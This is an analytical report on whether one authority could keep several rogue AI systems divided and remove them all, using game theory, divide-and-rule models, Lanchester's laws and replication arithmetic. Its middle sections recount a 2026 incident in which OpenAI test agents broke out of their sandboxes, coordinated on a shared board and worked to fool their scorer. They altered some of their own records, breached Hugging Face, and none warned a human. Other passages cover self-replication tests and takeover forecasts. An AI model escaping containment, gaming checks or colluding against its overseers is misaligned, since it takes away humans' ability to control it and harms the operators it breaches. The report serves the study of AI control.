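All this assumes that no contender would accept a share. The theorem prover and the bridge designer would, if they could be sure of getting it. But once the authority has fallen, any enforcer strong enough to make them keep to the split would be another contender. People who expect lone early attacks tend to think that rivals can't commit to a split in advance, while people who expect a coalition think that merging or some other technique will let them. The disagreement is mostly about enforcement, so an authority should give more weight to evidence on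 enforcement than to evidence that the systems want different things.

The agents that METR studied in early 2026, which overstepped to finish a task, fit neither picture well. Such an agent has little reason to overthrow anyone, but it may join others if that helps with the task, as agents did in the July attack on Hugging Face.

### A game with five systems

Whether a system strikes can depend heavily on what it expects the others to do. In a simple game, five rogue systems choose at the same time whether to strike, meaning act openly against the authority, or hold back. If at least three strike, the authority falls and each striker gains 10. If fewer strike, the authority survives and each striker loses 5. A system that holds back gets 0.

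Let P be the chance, in one system's estimation, that at least two of the other four will strike. Striking is then worth 10P − 5(1 − P), or 15P − 5 on average. This is more than 0 if P is above 1/3. To find out how willing the others must seem, suppose the system thinks that each of them will strike with the same probability q, independently of the rest. Then

P = 1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³,

because the two subtracted terms are the chances that none of the four strikes and that exactly one does. P reaches 1/3 when q is about 0.29. A system may therefore strike even if it thinks that each of the others will probably hold back.

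Now the authority offers 4 to every system that holds back, and pays regardless of the outcome. A system strikes only if 15P − 5 is more than 4, so P has to exceed 0.6 and q has to exceed about 0.44. The table shows that the offer is worth less if the authority can pay only when it survives. The last two rows show the effect of removing one or two systems without an offer.

| Situation | Chance needed that enough others strike | Chance needed for each of the others |
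|---|---|---|
| Five systems, no offer | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Five systems, 4 for holding back, paid whatever happens | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Five systems, 4 for holding back, paid only if the authority survives | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Four systems left, no offer | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Three systems left, no offer | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The systems in the game can combine without sharing an aim, because each cares only about its own payoff. The same five systems can all hold back or all strike, depending on what they expect each other to do. An offer of 4 makes holding back more robust, but a joint strike remains possible because a system that is certain the others will strike still prefers 10 to 4. A single message, or a public event that every system sees and takes as a signal, could move the group from one pattern to the other. The authority might itself provide that event by announcing its first removal.

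Removing systems makes a joint strike harder to assemble, and impossible once only two are left. A system that foresees this has a reason to strike while there are still three, so removing systems slowly and openly may cause the coalition it was meant to prevent.

Adding systems can help either the authority or the systems opposing it. If each of five systems independently strikes with probability 0.3, and three must strike to succeed, they succeed about 16 per cent of the time. With ten systems and the same threshold, the figure is about 62 per cent. But if ten systems need six strikers, it is about 5 per cent. The effect of adding systems therefore depends on whether the number of strikers needed also rises. If the authority's weak spot is one poorly guarded data centre, that number stays at three, so each new system makes a successful strike more likely.

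The game leaves out a lot about real systems, which differ in strength, can strike at different times and may misjudge the odds. The payoffs are invented, and nobody knows how to measure q for an actual AI system. The game is useful for showing which changes matter and in what direction.

### How rulers keep opponents divided

Political economists and lawyers have studied such games for decades, usually with a ruler or an employer in the authority's place. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) uses two standard games to classify the ways an outsider can stop others from cooperating. In a stag hunt, players do best if all cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone loses out, so each is tempted to play safe by not cooperating. The game with five systems is a kind of stag hunt. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can make a quick gain by cheating the other but has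 to weigh it against the loss of later cooperation.

The methods they examine include sabotaging communication, paying bribes and imposing penalties. Each changes a different number in the game with five systems. Without a channel, the systems find it harder to raise one another's q. A bribe makes holding back more valuable. A penalty makes failure worse, and if a failed strike lost a system 15 instead of 5, P would have to exceed 0.6, as with the offer of 4. A penalty requires no payment from the authority, but it may not be available, because a system that already expects deletion after a failed strike has little more to lose.

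The repeated game shows how an authority could break up a partnership without interfering with the channel between the partners. Suppose two rogue systems trade stolen computing time every day. Honest trade gives each a payoff of 3 a day. A system that cheats gets 5 once, but trust then ends and both get 1 a day. If d is the chance that the partnership lasts another day, honest trade is worth 3/(1 − d) in total and cheating is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Honest trade is worth at least as much as cheating only if d is at least one half. If the authority has a better than even chance each day of catching one of the partners, each gains more by cheating now and knows that the other does too.

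A ruler can also make it dangerous to propose a revolt. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) argue in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* that rulers who rob a whole country can stay in power because weak institutions let them divide citizens who could depose them by cooperating. In the model, the ruler threatens to punitively tax anyone who proposes a revolt and to give the proceeds to the people whose agreement the proposer needs. Nobody then proposes a revolt, so the ruler seldom has to carry out the threat.

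A similar approach can prevent some strikes in the game with five systems. Suppose the authority promises 12 to any system that holds back while exactly two others strike. The strikers are then one short, so the authority survives and can pay. This makes a strike of exactly three unstable, because each member would rather hold back and get 12 than strike and get 10. If nobody strikes, the authority owes nothing. The promise doesn't help against a strike of all five, because one system's refusal would still leave four strikers, enough to defeat the authority and leave it unable to pay.

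To rule out every strike, the authority would have to keep at least three systems from joining. It could pay three of them slightly more than 10 each, whatever happens. The remaining two can't succeed alone, so they hold back without being paid. The total is a little over 30, compared with 20 for paying 4 to all five, which would leave a strike possible.

Opponents tend to do badly when they receive separate offers. *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2008) analyses one defendant facing many plaintiffs when going to court has a fixed cost. The defendant makes separate take-it-or-leave-it offers, and the plaintiffs settle for less than the combined value of their claims. They do even worse if there are more of them or if the offers come one after another. An authority might likewise get better terms by approaching rogue systems separately, as long as they can't compare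 offers. Che and Spier also note that cheap settlements weaken the defendant's incentives. Similarly, a developer that can settle with rogue systems by conceding little may put less effort into preventing them.

Not everyone accepts the maxim. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, discusses a working paper in which Brenton Kenkel models a conqueror who demands tribute from a population made up of several groups. Kenkel disputes that a conqueror obviously gains when the groups fight one another. Fighting among rogue systems could also harm an authority, because systems that fight over servers may damage whatever else runs on them, and each has a motive to grow stronger in order to win. Keeping systems from trusting each other is therefore a safer goal than getting them to fight.

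How much does unity actually add to a side's chances? Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, put this question in mathematical form. Their subject is people who resist being replaced by AI, with the companies promoting AI on the other side, but the algebra works for any two sides. One side consists of m parts and the other of n parts, and s is the second side's total strength relative to the first's. They fight a series of battles, part against part. In the simplest version the first side wins each battle with probability

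p = 1/(1 + sm/n).

The first side wins the war once its victories outnumber its defeats by n, and loses it once its defeats outnumber its victories by m. If the first side is a group of rogue systems facing a single authority, n is 1. Suppose the authority is twice as strong as all the systems together. If the systems unite, they have a one in three chance of winning the war. If they split into five, each fights with a fifth of the strength, so p, the chance of winning a battle, drops to 1/11 and their chance of winning the war is about 10 per cent.

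Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against a strong enough opponent, but it can be a mistake against a weak one. If the systems' combined strength were ten times the authority's, they would win about 91 per cent of the time united and 98 per cent of the time split into five parts, because a divided side has to lose more battles before it is beaten. Dividing rogue systems is therefore most useful to an authority that is already strong, and may backfire on one that is badly outmatched.

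In the model, a larger coalition forms only if every member agrees to give something up for it. If victory brings each member a benefit b in every later period, and members discount the future at rate r, victory is worth b/(eʳ − 1) to each of them. A member agrees to unite only if this value, multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, is more than what it must give up. In the example, the increase is about 23 percentage points. With b equal to 1, a patient member with r at 0.1 would give up as much as about 2.2 to unite, while a short-sighted one with r at 1 would give up only about 0.14. Defeatism also divides a side, because a member who thinks uniting won't improve the odds has no reason to give anything up for it.

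Park and Tegmark want people to overcome short-sightedness, but the same trait in rogue systems would help the authority, because an agent that cares only about today's task has little reason to join a long campaign. The comparison is limited, since they call their historical evidence preliminary and it concerns people and states. AI systems may also find it much easier to unite if they can pass messages quickly or merge.

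### When offers fail

An authority could easily offer a rogue system some concessions, such as a promise to store its weights instead of deleting them, or supervised computing time to finish its project. The game with five systems assumed that a system which holds back is left alone or rewarded, but a real authority intends to shut it down. The system may reasonably suspect that the offer is a trick to keep it quiet until its turn to be shut down, and it can't sue if the authority breaks its word.

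Such doubt quickly destroys the value of an offer. Let k be the chance that the authority keeps its promise of 4, and suppose that otherwise it removes the system, which then loses 5. Holding back is worth 4k − 5(1 − k), or 9k − 5, and striking is still worth 15P − 5, so the system strikes if P is more than 0.6k. With complete trust, the threshold is 0.6, as before. With k at one half, it is 0.3, which is lower than the threshold of 1/3 when the authority left quiet systems alone. A system with no trust strikes on any chance of success, because it expects to lose 5 by holding back.

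The authority can raise k by making promises in public, by keeping them even when breaking them would be convenient, or by giving the reward to a third party in advance. A law that made some promises to AI systems enforceable would also help. So would offering only what the authority can reasonably deliver, since a system has little reason to believe in a reward that its overseers would obviously regret giving. A false offer to one rogue system might work once, but if the others find out, k falls for all of them.

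Some offers fail because the authority can't check whether the system has done its part. A system that is holding back looks the same from outside as one that is preparing in secret. It might surrender one copy, collect the payment and leave another copy running on a rented server. It might also split itself into ten claimants and ask to be paid ten times, which again raises the problem of counting systems by goal. And if going rogue reliably earns a reward, other agents may learn to try it. The authority can avoid some of these problems by paying for things it can confirm, such as the location of a copy of the weights, rather than for good behaviour in general.

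Suppose the five systems are copies with the same weights and have received the same offer. Each may reason that the other four will decide as it does, which leaves a choice between all five striking, worth 10 to each, and all five holding back, worth 4 to each. In that case, the authority can't exploit any system's doubts about the others, and it would have to offer each more than 10, or more than 50 in total.

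This effect can occur even when a system is unsure that the others will act as it does. Let c be the chance that the other four will do whatever this system does, and suppose that otherwise none of them strikes. Striking is worth 10c − 5(1 − c), so a system that has the offer of 4 will strike if c is above 0.6. A system that reasons more conventionally, treating the others' choices as already fixed, would hold back in the same situation if it expected the others to hold back. Nobody reliably knows which way current models would reason under pressure. Until someone does, an authority facing copies of one model should plan for them to act together. It can test an offer on one copy in isolation, because terms that satisfy one will probably satisfy the rest.

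## A case of isolated agents that joined forces: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another and began working together on a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had started with no communication channel or joint plan, so the incident tests whether isolation keeps agents uncoordinated. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the board. It came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

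### From separate sandboxes to a shared board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task specifies a program and a flaw in it, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the test to measure its models' full capabilities. From late on 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95 per cent of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

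By the afternoon of 8 July, some agents were leaving messages for one another. That night, an agent unaware of those messages decided its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas in a different place, which became the main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

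An earlier message board at OpenAI began in May, when an agent that lacked a file for a training task left a note asking whether any other agent had it, and grew from such notes. OpenAI wiped the board on 6 July when it replaced the internal service hosting it, but agents in the new runs had a replacement within about two days. The research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had occasionally rewarded the use of improvised channels, so deleting the messages did not remove the model's tendency to look for a channel.

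The number of agents also made contact likely. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a way to leave a message for others to read. The chance that none of them finds one is about 2 per cent. Isolation that is very reliable for one agent can therefore be almost certain to fail somewhere in a large group.

Even so, most of the agents never joined the board. If 20,000 were running, the 1,200 on the board were 6 per cent. The investigators found most of their final set of transcripts by searching for any trace of the board, so the remaining agents had probably never come across it. The low share is therefore weak evidence that agents chose to stay away.

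### A shared interest in cheating

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw, and OpenAI counted 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was almost fifty times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board if they had more room to keep reasoning.

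An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, so a general way to fool the automated scorer would help every agent in that position. One agent's pass took nothing away from the others. Unlike the theorem prover and the bridge designer, which had to divide their servers, these agents could all benefit from the same discovery.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit the flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could apparently have passed by submitting the flags. Their mistaken belief led them to spend days on joint research.

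The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Along the way, agents broke out of their isolation and altered small parts of some of their own records. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Many agents gave several reasons. The model found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check the model's sorting closely. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report also emphasises the search for solutions.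 Wijk and colleagues support their emphasis on the scorer with the agents' written reasoning, though they admit that the two motives were often hard to separate.

### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of findings, and it became a leading coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. The investigators sampled 30 runs at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to this agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

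The agents also developed rules for sharing work. They used HOLD to tell others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal, and a job could have an owner. In one team, a job's owner went silent. Another agent looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and took over when nobody objected. The owner thanked it on returning. Other attempts at coordination went badly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto on a risky proposal before going ahead, and another complained that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

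On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. An authority trying to disrupt the group with forged orders would have had less than five days before the group began to protect itself.

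Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left and asked them to try experiments that could crash their runs. One agent agreed and then tried to delay for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others, and the first agent apparently went ahead.

These sacrifices were often smaller than they looked. Many volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the flag. The agent that invented one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt just before submitting because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. But agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators saw little sign of free-riding. They also found a few cases of trade, in which one agent offered another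 a service in return for the same service.

Agents needed little persuasion to join the attack. Of the 533 active on the board around the time it started, more than 90 per cent soon took part, many after writing that it was outside their task. Ethical objections seldom kept an agent from taking part, though at least one refused because it recognised the activity as malicious. Objections did sometimes stop particular acts. One agent continued the attack but held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. In another case, an agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, but complied when another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access).

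None of the agents is known to have warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. This is discouraging for an authority that hopes rogue systems will inform on each other. But these agents weren't rivals, and nobody had given them an obvious place to report, so the case doesn't rule out informers in other circumstances.

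### Whether removing the coordinator would have stopped it

Removing the leading coordinator would probably have slowed some projects without stopping the group. The board and the method for producing flags existed before the coordinator arrived. Its share of assignments fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July, as traffic on the board peaked. By then, other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face, and the leading coordinator seems to have lost interest in the attack after it produced nothing useful for its plans.

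Removing the coordinator on 9 July might still have mattered. One line of experiments on the scorer had largely stopped after initial enthusiasm. The coordinator revived it by appointing new owners and having them recruit volunteers, and the experiments eventually yielded part of the information the agents wanted. Without a coordinator, the group might have continued to share discoveries but dropped projects that needed several days of organised work.

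At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, an accident stopped a large fraction of the agents at once. All eleven agents that the investigators' AI analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that day, and activity fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators can't alone explain the drop, because so many ordinary agents stopped too. On 13 July another agent was coordinating work, and the remaining agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service.

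The wipe of 6 July and the mass stop of 12 July both suggest that this kind of group can rebuild. Agents replaced a lost channel within about two days, and a new coordinator was active about a day after the earlier ones were gone. An authority that removed only the board or only the most active agent would have needed to follow up quickly. The remaining agents could read what others had left, and most ran on the same weights, so if one could organise the group well, the others probably could too.

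### Who noticed, and when

Wijk and colleagues suspect that some external process caused the mass stop on 12 July, but they don't know what it was. The stop is not known to have been a response to the attack. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

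| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An OpenAI security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI replaced the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion | It shut the agents out |
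| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | The two companies found matching evidence | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had noticed message-board activity as early as May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the board's significance in early July. At that point, the company had not yet recognised communication between agents as a danger in itself.

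The alert of 19 July came from a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. On that day, agents running on another unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. They didn't need to agree on anything with the earlier agents, or even run at the same time. Stopping every agent in a group may therefore not be enough if other agents can still find what the group discovered.

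Shutting down the model took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked its weights. On 29 July they shut down one more version, which had been receiving little traffic. They had missed it for several days, even though the whole company was on alert and they were searching OpenAI's own computers for a model it had built.

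### What the investigators could and could not check

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their remit excluded OpenAI's response and the later intrusion into its own systems, so the account of who noticed what comes largely from OpenAI.

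At first they worked with about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only around 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The third visit gave them most of the rest. To test how complete the new set was, they picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and found a likely author for 99. A large part of the activity on the main board is therefore unlikely to be missing, though agents also communicated elsewhere.

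Interpreting the material was harder than collecting it. Many transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. They also could not test the research model's behavior because they had no access to it. The number of messages is therefore much better established than the motives behind them, and the coordinator's share of assignments is a rough estimate.

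### Rebellion or badly specified software

Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, considers the incident far more severe than any misalignment made public before it. Six months earlier, the typical case was a single agent that edited a test or looked up an answer it wasn't supposed to see. She feels that the incident is more than halfway from that typical case to a full AI takeover. She expects that within about six months of the report, leading agents will be able to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company. Such a deployment could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to find it. If the company meanwhile handed more of its work to AI, the deployment might gain control of the company and, through it, of systems that governments depend on.

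Cotra accepts that the July agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer and were not trying very hard to hide from people. She worries that a similar group could put the same effort into deceiving human investigators, and that the next case might then be much harder to discover.

A less dramatic reading is that the agents were badly specified software, and that "rebellion" is the wrong word for what they did. OpenAI gave them impossible tasks, trained them to persist and collaborate, and sometimes rewarded them for getting round obstacles in ways it had not intended. That made communicating and deceiving the scorer useful ways to pass a test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its account of the intrusion, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI says that in early experiments the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a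 hundredfold when it used the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. This was the company's own test, but it suggests that the set-up mattered a great deal.

The deflationary reading explains the motives better. Nothing in the investigators' account shows agents seeking lasting power, and Cotra's forecast requires agents' goals to change as well as their abilities. But this reading is less reassuring about containment, because hundreds of agents knew that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, and Hugging Face had to remove them whatever their reasons. Correcting the impossible tasks would remove much of the incentive to cheat on this test, but it would not by itself remove a habit, learned in training, of seeking out other agents.

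### Agents from different developers

The incident shows that isolation can fail among agents with compatible aims, nearly all of them copies of one model. It is much weaker evidence about systems from different developers with different aims. Shared weights may have helped the agents understand very short messages, and OpenAI had trained them to work together. They also did not face the main difficulty in the threshold game, because an agent could benefit from joining without first being confident that enough others would act.

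GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack shows that different models can cooperate, though both models came from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents also improvised message boards, so the habit may not be specific to OpenAI's training. Later agents in AISI's exercise also picked up what an earlier one had left behind. These cases make contact between unrelated systems more plausible, but they don't show whether such systems would keep helping each other once one could gain at the other's expense.

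A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could put agents from two developers on a closed network with a shared message board, including some models not trained to collaborate. Every agent could pass its task in half the trials, while in the other half one developer's agents could pass only if the other developer's agents failed. Researchers could also remove the busiest coordinator in some trials, chosen at random. If the agents kept sharing discoveries when only one side could pass, an authority would have good reason to expect rogue systems with rival aims to combine. If they stopped, the cooperation seen in July would seem much more likely to have come from a shared interest in fooling the scorer.

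## Working out whether one authority can remove them all

An authority that expects several rogue systems to stay divided still has to work out whether it can remove them all. The main reason to think so is that it can use its full strength against each system in turn. But any system it misses may copy itself and start the problem again, which is the main reason for doubt.

### Beating divided opponents one at a time

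The standard way to calculate how much being divided weakens a force comes from *Aircraft in Warfare*, by the engineer Lanchester (1916). He argued that extra men were of limited use in battles fought with swords, because each man could usually fight only one opponent at a time. Long-range guns changed this by letting many soldiers fire at the same target.

Let B and R be the numbers of soldiers on two sides. If all of them can fire at the enemy, each side loses men at a rate proportional to the enemy's numbers:

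dB/dt = −cR and dR/dt = −kB,

where c and k measure how quickly one soldier on each side puts opponents out of action. If the soldiers are equally effective, c equals k, and dividing one equation by the other gives B dB = R dR. B² − R² therefore stays the same throughout the battle, and a side's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. This is Lanchester's square law.

Suppose the authority has a force of 100 and each of three rogue systems has a force of 50. If the authority fights them one at a time, it has √(100² − 50²), or about 87, left after the first fight, about 71 after the second and 50 after the third. But if the three systems combine, they win with √(150² − 100²), or about 112, left.

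Lanchester's own example shows how much depends on timing. An army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 if it fights them one after the other, since 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies have time to join, they outmatch it by 49 to 25, the ratio of 70² to 50².

Under the law, an authority also loses strength by dividing its own people. Lanchester calculated that a navy that has to keep its ships in two separate halves needs about 40 per cent more ships to be as strong as before. Better weapons make up for small numbers only slowly, because a force half the size has to be four times as effective per person to be equally strong.

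### Where the law fails for software

The square law assumes that soldiers can see what they are shooting at. When they fire into an area without seeing their targets, Lanchester's rule is that strength grows only in proportion to numbers, so concentrating a force has no direct advantage. Under this rule, the authority would fall from 100 to 50 in defeating the first system, then it and the second system would destroy each other, leaving the third untouched. Lanchester also noted that the square law does not apply to a small force that is concealed or dug in, and a rogue deployment that is hard to find resembles such a force.

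The law also assumes that each side's numbers only fall and that neither side withdraws. A rogue AI system can break both assumptions, because it can copy itself during the fight or lie dormant until the search is over.

One of the failed assumptions works in the authority's favour. Soldiers kill each other, but a rogue agent rarely puts the people hunting it out of action. An authority with 100 investigators will probably still have about 100 after it has removed three systems. It loses time instead, so the size of its force matters less than how fast it can remove systems compared with how fast they spread.

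The law has a mixed record even in war. Lanchester expected it to apply to fights between aircraft, but *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* uses data from air campaigns to show that it does not. According to the article, outnumbered air defenders need to disperse and use their aircraft sparingly. An authority should therefore not rely on the exact figures. The point about timing still holds without them because systems that can't yet help each other are easier to deal with under almost any rule.

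### One survivor may be enough

Suppose there are 50 rogue deployments, and each has a 2 per cent chance of surviving the authority's efforts, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64 per cent. To bring this below 5 per cent, the authority would have to cut each deployment's chance of survival to about 0.1 per cent. An authority that is 98 per cent reliable against any single deployment will therefore probably fail to remove all 50.

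The result depends on the deployments being independent. If all 50 were so alike that they survived or failed together, the chance of any surviving would be only 2 per cent, but if one survived, all 50 would.

Uncoordinated systems are easier to defeat individually, but removing all of them can be harder, which weakens the case for welcoming disunity. Members of a coordinated group leave links to one another, as the July agents did on their message board, and an investigator who finds one member can follow those links to the rest. Without such links, fifty deployments may need fifty separate searches.

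A second search helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If it also catches 98 per cent of deployments, the chance that at least one survives both searches drops to about 2 per cent. To keep the searches independent, the authority should base the second on different evidence, such as electricity use or billing records instead of network traffic.

Waiting also provides information. Suppose a surviving deployment has an 80 per cent chance of revealing itself within a month. If a month passes and none does, the chance that at least one remains falls from 64 per cent to about 18 per cent. This estimate would be much too optimistic if a system were deliberately lying dormant.

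A surviving copy won't necessarily rebuild the population. Suppose each copy produces another every four days on average, the authority finds and removes each copy after eight days on average, and both happen at random. In the standard model of births and deaths, the line made up of one survivor and its descendants has a 50 per cent chance of dying out. With five survivors, the chance that all five lines die out is about 3 per cent.

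### A race between copying and removal

If copies double every four days, N copies produce about 0.173N new ones a day. An authority that can remove 20 a day reduces their number only if 0.173N is less than 20, or N is below about 115. Near that threshold, a small difference in the number of copies or the removal rate can determine whether the authority removes them all.

| Copies at the start | Time to remove them if they don't multiply | Result if they double every four days |
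|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 days | All gone after about 3 days |
| 100 | 5 days | All gone after about 12 days |
| 110 | 5.5 days | All gone after about 18 days |
| 130 | 6.5 days | About 280 copies after two weeks |

The break-even number is the number of removals per day, multiplied by the doubling time in days and divided by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). Making the copies take twice as long to double in number therefore helps as much as doubling the removal team. If the authority can't quickly train more investigators, it may do better to make computing power harder to get.

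The calculation assumes that the authority removes copies one by one. If it finds a sign that all copies share and can search for it automatically, it can remove a proportion of the copies each day, however many there are. If the copies double every four days, their number falls when the authority removes more than about 16 per cent of the remaining copies daily. Automatic searching is probably the authority's best hope against a large number of identical copies, though it helps less if the deployments run on different models.

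Growth would also slow on its own once the copies had used up the computers within their reach. A limit of 500 copies would benefit the world, but 500 is still far more than this authority can clear at 20 a day.

### How well AI systems can copy themselves

The four-day doubling time is invented, and there is little evidence for a real one. In 2024, METR described rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown on their own, as a distinct threat. Until recently, leading models could not complete every step of the process, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

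Models have since improved quickly at the separate steps. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, though it found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions at the time, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. RepliBench, AISI's set of such tests, covers component tasks rather than the whole process. AISI therefore treats failure on these tasks as good evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't claim that a model that passes them all can.

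Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told an agent to break into a target computer and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software the copy needs to act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. Qwen3.6-27B, a model with openly published weights that is small enough to run on one processor, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, compared with 2 of 36 for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. The Claude models copied the weights of a Qwen model because they had no access to their own.

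These figures exclude refusals, which can make up a large share of runs. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in 9 of the other 47. The targets were also deliberately easy, each with a single simple flaw and no further defences, and the researchers had provided the computing power the copy would need. In July, agents showed they could break into a real company's systems, but they did not have to find somewhere to host a copy of their weights.

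In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it spread through the United States and Finland to India without further human help. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If every copy kept reproducing at that pace, an authority removing 20 copies a day could offset the growth from only about one copy. But the researchers had set up each new machine, and a rogue agent would have to find its own.

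Success rates were also low when the larger Qwen model had to start the next attack by itself, with a working copy produced in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, a copy would need about 16 attempts on average to produce one successor, and the number of copies grows only if the average copy produces more than one before the authority removes it. The speed of the process in a laboratory is therefore a poor guide to the doubling time outside. That depends mostly on how many suitable machines agents can find and enter, which none of these tests measured.

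In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. The review came out after the Palisade tests but covers only systems released up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the newer models used in those tests. Uuk and colleagues also point out that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without taking irresponsible risks. An authority that waits for realistic proof of replication may therefore get it only from a real incident.

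The authority also can't count on developers to keep measuring the growth rate. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has removed autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer holds up releases because of this ability.

### Whether an authority can deny them computing power

Some people doubt that an authority could keep computing power from rogue agents, because suitable processors are scattered around the world and nobody keeps a complete register of them. Even if sellers in some countries check buyers strictly, sellers in others may not. Agents working in many small, separate groups might also be as hard to eliminate as insurgents or criminal hacking networks, which have often survived large efforts to stop them.

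Agents need money as well as processors, and payments for computing leave records that an authority can use. Agents leave more traces as they do more work. They would also fall behind lawful users over time if suppliers were more careful about who received the newest chips.

Even people who expect some agents to survive tend to accept that authorities could keep them away from most of the world's computing power. The two sides disagree mainly about whether authorities could remove the last few small deployments.

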